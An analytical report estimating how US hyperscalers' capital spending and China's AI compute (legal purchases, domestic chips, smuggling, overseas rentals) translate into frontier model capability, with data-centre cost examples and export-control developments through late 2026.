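# US hyperscalers and Chinese AI labs: how much of a lead does capital spending buy?

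## The two strategies and the question to be judged

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, but they spend very different amounts of money doing it. Most of the American money comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, by the independent analyst Fitzgerald (2026). Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power equipment. By comparison, 21 large US companies, including Exxon Mobil, Walmart and the biggest carmakers and railroads, planned a combined $180 billion or so for the same year, according to *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026).

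Chinese spending is harder to add up. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reported that Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan and Tencent 81.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At November's rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $20 billion, against $210 billion for the four American companies in the same quarter. The ratio is nearly eleven to one, but it leaves out ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok. In May ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion for the year, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). That figure was preliminary, but adding a quarter of it to the Chinese total would bring the ratio below six to one.

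The gap in chips is wider. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five US hyperscalers, the four above plus Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to seven months, according to a UK government estimate that NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July 2026, or by up to nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November.

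Fourteen times the chips, then, and a lead of less than a year. How much of that lead did the spending buy?

### Who competes

Hyperscalers and labs are different kinds of company, though headlines often set American hyperscalers against Chinese labs. A lab is an organisation that trains its own large AI models, whether or not it owns a data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known American labs, rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google is both a hyperscaler and the owner of a lab, Google DeepMind. It has roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power but rents a good deal of that to outside customers, including Anthropic.

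Meta owns its data centres, trains its own models and, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has no public cloud business, as International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* points out. If capital spending turned directly into capability, Meta would be a good place to see it, though its advertising and news feeds also use chips. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as real contenders for the frontier, meaning the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached. In late November the top-scoring public model was Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, which rents its data centre capacity.

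China has its own hyperscalers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run large data centres and train models in them. There are also smaller labs, such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. Gul counts dozens of Chinese model makers, including the phone and car maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

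| Company | Main models | Where its computing power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Rents, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Claude | Rents, chiefly from Google and Amazon |
| Google | Gemini | Owns; also rents out |
| Meta | Muse | Owns |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Grok | Owns; also rents out |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Mainly landlords, though Amazon has its own models | Own; rent out |
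| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Qwen; Hy; Doubao and Seedance | Own; also rent overseas |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | V and R series; Kimi; GLM; M series | Varies; Moonshot and Z.ai have relied on rented overseas capacity |

Gul calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai minor players in China, and by size they are. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring Chinese model in late November, so in both countries the company with the best public model was not one of the big builders.

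### Chips, training and open weights

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. To produce each piece of text, the computer performs a great many multiplications with those weights. An AI chip can do thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. This computing power is commonly called "compute". Analysts add up the compute of different chips by converting it into "H100-equivalents", with Nvidia's H100 as the usual yardstick. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes.

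Training sets a model's weights, which start out random and produce gibberish. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats across trillions of words. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skill. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

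Inference means running the finished model, usually to answer users. Every answer takes compute, so a popular model needs chips long after its training has ended. In July 2026, for example, demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's capacity, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

A lab can keep its weights private and sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, or it can publish the weights. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it, although the lab may keep the training data and code secret. Publishing limits what the lab can charge, since customers can rent chips and run the model themselves.

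All this costs so much partly because the quantities are enormous. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power supply (American sites use other chips, so their figure will differ). OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 21 times as many as Horinger holds. The quantities also keep growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute behind the most notable models has risen 4.1-fold a year since 2010, which compounds to more than a thousandfold in five years. The equipment also ages quickly. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment,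 which generally have useful lives of six years.

### From scaling laws to December 2026

The spending rests on a belief, formed between 2020 and 2023, that more compute produces more capable models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and training compute increase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, was over a hundred times the size of its predecessor and far more capable. GPT-4 added further evidence in 2023. If capability followed compute, whoever bought the most chips would lead, and a government that could withhold chips could hold a rival back. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it has tightened the rules several times since.

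DeepSeek was the first serious challenge to this view. It released a general model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights and reported a training cost of under $6 million, which excluded earlier research and experiments. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview.

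Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*). Shares elsewhere in the supply chain also fell that day, by roughly 15% at Oracle, 20% at the power company Constellation and more than a quarter at its peer Vistra (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

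Shares in the companies that buy the chips held up fairly well. Between the closes of 24 and 27 January, Taboga's figures show Amazon up 0.2%, Meta up 1.9%, Microsoft down 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent, down 4.2%. The pattern looks like a bet that the world will need fewer chips if a frontier-class model costs a few million dollars to train, though Taboga warns that the dates fell in an earnings season and that the price falls do not isolate DeepSeek's effect. Demand for AI chips did not in fact decline over the next eighteen months, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone the four big American spenders spent 84% as much as in all of 2024.

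Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived in mid-July 2026 and ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* said that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Share prices fell again, but this time Moonshot's Chinese rivals fell further than Nvidia. Nvidia lost 4.6%, while Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu, lost 35.1% and MiniMax lost 17.1%. K3 was expensive by Chinese standards and Moonshot did not claim to have trained it exceptionally cheaply, so Taboga interprets the episode as the arrival of another credible seller, which is bad news mainly for rivals with little to sell besides their models.

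In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. These scores are not directly comparable with July's because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

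### From spending to months of lead

Both of those market panics, and a good deal of policy argument, jump from one end of a long chain to the other. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that people who fear China's AI progress mistake resources for useful capabilities. It is just as easy to make that mistake about American resources. The whole chain runs like this:

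spending → chips → compute that reaches a lab → training runs → effective compute → capability → months of lead

Any step between capital spending and a lead can fail. To see how much this matters, suppose a company called Big spends $100 billion and a company called Small spends $10 billion.

Both companies have to turn their money into chips. Say each spends 60% of its budget on them, and a billion dollars buys Big one unit of computing power. Small, cut off from the best chips by export controls, gets half a unit for the same money. Big then has 60 units and Small has 3, so a ten-to-one lead in spending becomes a twenty-to-one lead in computing power. Higher prices can also raise spending without adding machines. Meta, for example, attributed one of its increases in forecast capex in 2026 to more expensive components.

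Next, the chips have to reach a lab. Big is a cloud company and gives its own lab a quarter of its capacity, or 15 units, while the rest goes to customers. Small gives its lab 80%, or 2.4 units. In the real world, Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. A lab can also rent chips that its own country's companies never bought.

A lab then has to divide its compute between serving users and research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. If Big's lab does the same, it has 7.5 units for research and training. Small's lab has fewer users to serve and keeps three quarters of its compute, or 1.8 units. Both figures overstate what goes into a finished model, because in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

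Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If scarcity has led Small to methods twice as efficient as Big's, its 1.8 units of training compute amount to 3.6 units of effective compute. Big's advantage is then about two to one in effective compute, compared with twenty to one in chips.

Compute is only one source of capability. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with domestic compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. One way they can do the latter is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that learns from its rival's model gets some of the benefit of the rival's spending without paying for it.

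The last step is to convert the advantage into months. "The gap" normally means how long ago the best models were as capable as the follower's are now, so it depends on how fast the best models improve. Suppose, crudely, that capability depends on effective compute alone. If the leader's effective compute triples every year, a two-to-one advantage gives a lead of about eight months. If it grows tenfold a year, the same advantage gives less than four. Someone who assumed tripling and used the ten-to-one spending ratio would have predicted a lead of about 25 months.

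It is just as unsafe to infer from the size of the lead how well the money was spent. An observer who saw only the eight-month gap might decide that Big had wasted most of its money, when seven eighths of its chips were serving customers.

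## What US capital spending buys, and how much of it reaches frontier training

We can do a rough version of the calculation we did with Big's invented accounts using real ones. The five US hyperscalers published their latest quarterly results between 10 September and 29 October 2026. Fitzgerald compiled the figures for four of them. Oracle's figures come from CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* and Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*.

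| Company | Capex, latest quarter | Company's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion in 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion in 2026 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion in 2026 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion (June to August) | About $70 billion in the year to May 2027, plus $20–25 billion in prepayments for components |

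Amazon and Alphabet both spent more than twice as much as a year earlier. Microsoft's July forecast was $5 billion higher, but its finance chief told analysts that some capacity it had expected from other companies arrived late, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Published totals differ a little, usually because definitions differ. The Financial Times put Amazon's spending at $75.8 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is $3 billion less than Fitzgerald's figure, probably because Fitzgerald counts finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit. Oracle's customers had prepaid about $11.4 billion of its $28.5 billion in spending, so about two fifths of the total was other companies' money.

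Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four biggest spenders will probably reach a combined trillion dollars unless the industry deliberately slows down. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Oracle, by contrast, expects its spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

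The accounts give only clues to how much of this money is for AI. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its capex went on technical infrastructure to support AI. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its capex on short-lived assets (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*), but these include ordinary processors and storage as well as AI chips. Amazon spent only 65% of its capex on AWS, its cloud division, which still buys plenty of equipment for ordinary cloud computing. Amazon's other $27.6 billion, presumably for warehouses and delivery among other things, was 13% of the four biggest spenders' capex that quarter. Any figure for AI's share of the total is a guess, but four fifths seems reasonable.

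### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI keeps a directory of large AI data centres, which it studies using satellite images, building permits and company filings. Its *Methodology* puts the cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power the computing equipment alone can draw. (The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average.) Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment account for the other $12 billion.

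Google's accounts support that split: its 65% for servers and networking is close to Epoch AI's 68%.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in detail the loans behind Anthropic's expansion, which provide another check on the model. Investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the model's $12 billion, allowing for whatever the developers put in themselves. Other lenders committed $34.5 billion for "more than 1 GW" of Google-designed chips and the racks that hold them. The chips cost about $24 billion per gigawatt if they fill all 1.43 gigawatts, and about $34.5 billion if they fill only just over 1 gigawatt. The model's $26 billion falls within this wide range.

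Company announcements often don't specify whether a gigawatt figure refers to IT power alone or to a site's total demand, which includes cooling and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that total demand at peak is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. A "one-gigawatt" campus may therefore have only 700 or 800 megawatts for computing, with an estimated cost of about $30 billion instead of $38 billion.

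### A worked example: Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. By November an Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, had passed it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 is a good example because SpaceX disclosed its chips when the company went public. The site has about 440,000 chips, all from Nvidia, and their servers draw around 830 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the results of the following steps.

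1. Power: other IT equipment adds about 14% to the servers' demand, and 830 × 1.14 gives 946 megawatts of IT power.
2. Computing power: Epoch AI compares each chip's top speed with that of an H100, using the 8-bit arithmetic common in frontier training. Each of these chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the site holds 1.112 million H100-equivalents.
3. Cost: 946 megawatts at $38 million each comes to about $36 billion. The directory lists $35.8 billion.
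4. Cost per unit: $35.8 billion divided by 1.112 million is about $32,200 per H100-equivalent.

The last number is an uncertain estimate, made without access to SpaceX's spending records. Epoch AI applies the same price per watt to every site, whatever chips it holds, so its cost per H100-equivalent depends entirely on how much power the site needs per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 850 watts, while Huawei's site at Horinger, estimated at $79,000 per H100-equivalent, needs about 2,100. The estimated cost gap between the two sites therefore reflects a difference in energy efficiency, not in equipment prices. If Huawei's equipment costs less per watt than Nvidia's, the true gap is smaller.

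The power figures are estimates too. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though figures for sites with disclosed chips should be more accurate.

The four biggest spenders plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. At $32,200 apiece, that would buy nearly 23 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 20 million the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. That estimate is too high, because not all of the money goes into finished AI sites. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to maintaining existing systems.

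### From order to operation

SpaceX began clearing the land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025. The first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by mid-October, less than eight months later. The total reached 556,000 in April 2026 and 1.112 million in June. Epoch AI expects 1.8 million by late February 2027, at a cumulative cost of $58 billion.

This is fast. SpaceX installed its own gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get quicker approval. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks by planned size, should be complete in 2028. Where satellite images show only a finished roof, Epoch AI assumes it will take another 150 days to fit out the interior, install and connect the racks, and start running the first chips.

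Installing the chips takes less time. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. But buyers have to reserve chips well in advance, and Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

So it is a mistake to match a quarter's capex with the models released that quarter. The four biggest spenders invested $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but a model released that autumn depends more on the roughly $114 billion they invested in the same quarter of 2025.

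Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Google depreciates servers over six years and data centres over seven to 40. By Epoch AI's split, Colossus 2 contains about $24.5 billion of servers and networking and $11.3 billion of everything else. The servers and networking would cost $4.1 billion a year over six years, and the rest would add less than $0.6 billion a year over 20 years. A purchase of $35.8 billion therefore becomes an annual charge of under $5 billion, before electricity, staff and interest. Labs that rent computing pay something closer to the annual charge, so a year of hyperscaler capex is not directly comparable with a year of a lab's computing bills.

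Chips also become outdated long before they wear out. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. If so, about two thirds of that stock was less than a year old by December. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capex at over $2 trillion, but most of the computing power that matters now came from the last year or two of that spending.

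### Who uses the chips

The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. That is a measure of who owns the chips. For who uses them, Epoch AI has separate estimates covering five leading labs, built from disclosed power capacity, financial filings and its own data-centre research:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
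|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the total depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests about 16 million if chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two quarters, which would put the labs' share at 38% or 51%. "Under half" is probably right, but it depends on an installation time that nobody knows exactly.

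The rest goes to smaller model developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI unrelated to chatbots, such as biology, video generation and social media recommendations. Some of it also runs frontier models. For example, when Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model through its own cloud, the chips involved are probably not counted in OpenAI's total. Counting such use for OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the labs' share by up to five percentage points.

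An AI lab can get much less computing capacity than its parent company owns, as Google's DeepMind does. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Gemini. DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and recommendations. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, DeepMind has 1.58 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI rents. The ranges for the two labs overlap so much that either could be ahead.

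A company's capex can overstate or understate the computing power available to its frontier lab. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but its frontier lab used about a million, and much of the rest went to feeds and advertising. Meta has also begun renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and rented chips generally appear in the owner's capex instead of Meta's. It is taking only a 20% share in two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029.

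SpaceX built Colossus 2 for its own lab but now shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, so not all of the $35.8 billion can be credited to Grok.

These shares are changing quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. The five labs' share has probably risen since December 2025, so spending may become a better guide to frontier work.

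### Inside the lab

Not every lab has the even split between customers and research that OpenAI had in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's analysis of figures the company had to publish before listing on the stock market. At most 27% went on serving paying customers and about 7% on free access to Claude, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of the model. A year earlier, serving paying customers accounted for up to 44%.

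That 66% covers final training runs, every failed experiment, and all the work that Anthropic's staff give to Claude, including most of the company's programming. The filing does not give a separate figure for the final runs. The best evidence on their share is still that OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments in 2024, though this is old for the field and comes from another company. It does at least fit the scale of the hardware, since Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time.

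Anthropic's computing costs reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and have been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's amended filing supports the quarterly figure. Computing costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half's $8.95 billion leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

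That $10 billion is about 4% of the five hyperscalers' $239 billion for roughly the same quarter. OpenAI planned to spend some $50 billion on computing in 2026, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, which brings the combined share of the two best-known American labs to about 9%. This understates their part in the build-out, because rent lags far behind purchases when everyone is expanding this fast. At the end of 2025, the two labs had 15–20% of the world's working chips.

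Promised spending is even harder to use, because the sums stretch over many years and overlap. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Google reports $924 billion in future purchase commitments, and Meta has about $825 billion in commitments, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). At least $114.5 billion of Anthropic's total is for Google's chips and cloud services. Google has to build or buy these before it can rent them out, so adding a lab's commitments to its cloud provider's capex counts the same machines twice.

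Frontier training accounts for only part of total capex, and treating the two as the same is the most common error. DeepMind used about 40% of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If it divided them as OpenAI did, research and training used 20% of Google's total, and if final training runs took less than half of that, they used under 10%. Those shares of the $51.4 billion that Google spent in the third quarter of 2026 come to about $10 billion for research and training together and less than $5 billion for final runs. Both estimates are rough, since DeepMind may well divide its chips differently. The larger estimate is the better guide to a lab's lead, because labs use experiments to learn what to put into their final runs.

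A company's capital spending is a poor measure of how much computing power its own AI lab has. Amazon spends more than any other company but has no lab among the five in Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI probably had the most computing power of the five, and nearly all the capital spending behind it was by other companies.

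## How much computing power Chinese labs have

Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. The company expects to keep spending at about this rate through 2027 and then gradually cut back, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier, and wants over 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Neither company earned enough to cover its capital expenditure for the quarter, with Tencent 69 billion yuan short and Alibaba 34 billion.

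Outsiders know ByteDance's spending only from leaks. The Straits Times reported that in May the company was discussing spending $70 billion, nearly three times the about $25 billion it spent in 2025. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* gives a much lower figure, just over 200 billion yuan, but that covers only AI infrastructure.

If Tencent's fourth quarter matches its third, and Alibaba spends at its latest rate all year, the two will spend about $67 billion in 2026. Adding ByteDance brings the total to between $97 billion and $137 billion. The four biggest American spenders plan to spend about $730 billion, five to eight times as much. The Rhodium Group, a think tank, estimated that American data-centre investment in 2025 was about ten times China's, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). The ratio may have fallen since then, but the two comparisons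 don't cover quite the same things.

### Where the chips come from

Chinese labs get chips in four ways, and only some of them show up in Chinese companies' capex. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count them all:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
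| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers publish accounts. They include about 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed. After the US government banned the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures arithmetic speed, which Nvidia had cut drastically in the H20. But the H20 has plenty of fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, may beat the H100 at inference. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users these chips can serve.

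Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the domestic total. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes a distant second with about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk estimated that the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were equivalent to 312,000 H100s. This is the median of 200,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every unknown from a plausible range. The estimate was 240,000 before news of a single criminal case, over an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, raised it by 30%.

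The estimate for rented capacity is the weakest of the four because it depends heavily on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle, and because the big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. If Oracle owns the chips in Johor, some of the American capital spending in the previous section is paying for Chinese AI.

ChinaTalk published another estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from what China would need to train and run its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after they had finished, so the agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within a factor of ten.

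### Five per cent, ten per cent or fourteen

Epoch AI has published three figures that look hard to reconcile. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. Smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that alone is over 3% of the world total.

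The figures count different things. The 5% covers Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese customers bought openly, plus Huawei's, and Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and foreign rentals. We can start from there and add the missing pieces, taking the world total as 20 million H100-equivalents and borrowing ChinaTalk's numbers where Epoch AI has none:

| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
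|---|---|---|
| Openly bought Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei's | About 1.05 million | 5% |
| Plus other Chinese chipmakers | 1.25 million | 6% |
| Plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 1.9 million | 9–10% |
| Plus capacity rented abroad | 2.9 million | 14% |

The third row is close to Epoch AI's 10%. Smuggled chips make up about a third of it, which is also the share given in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The match may be partly luck. The 10% figure comes from customs and production data and may run into 2026, and customs records catch only some of the smuggling. (China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.)

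The last row matters most for judging what Chinese labs can do, because a lab can train a model on rented chips as well as on its own. It also changes the comparison this report began with. Five American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much computing power as Chinese companies officially own, but only about five times as much as Chinese companies can use. Quoting the 5% as China's total computing power leaves out nearly two thirds of it.

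Even so, dozens of Chinese model makers have to share the country's 2.8 million H100-equivalents with the shopping and video recommendation systems that also run on AI chips. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

### What the export rules allow

The US government bars Nvidia from selling China its two most recent generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered applications to export the older H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chip must stay below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory has to test it. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. A 25% tariff also applies.

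Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government wants them to buy Chinese chips and has restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so these 600,000 alone would raise China's 2.8 million by about a fifth.

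The figure of 600,000 chips is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000. Either most of the chips were sold in other quarters or have not yet been booked as sales, or the figure is wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

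Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy at home. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes off much of that access. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Providers that already exceed that limit have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving the customer. Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

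The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* points out that Alibaba and ByteDance develop AI models alongside their commercial work in Malaysia, so the exemption will be awkward to police.

How much the rule hurts Chinese labs depends on whether they were training models on rented chips or only using them to serve users. ChinaTalk doubts that they could do large-scale training abroad, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems unconvincing, because training needs very fast connections between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers can be a continent away.

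Chinese labs also appear to have trained on chips they could not legally import. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found traces of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of Chinese models. The labs must have either rented those chips or obtained smuggled ones. Tencent may also rely on restricted chips for training, since it told analysts that its next model would take longer because of the restrictions, but that its cloud business could run on Chinese chips.

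The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rentals provide 24% of China's AI computing power in 2026 and smuggling another 22%, Mint reports. Nearly half of the total therefore comes through channels that Washington is now trying to shut. The Commerce Department is increasing its export-control officers abroad from eight to 20. Some of the rented chips may end up in China anyway, since small operators in Southeast Asia with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips than to look for new tenants.

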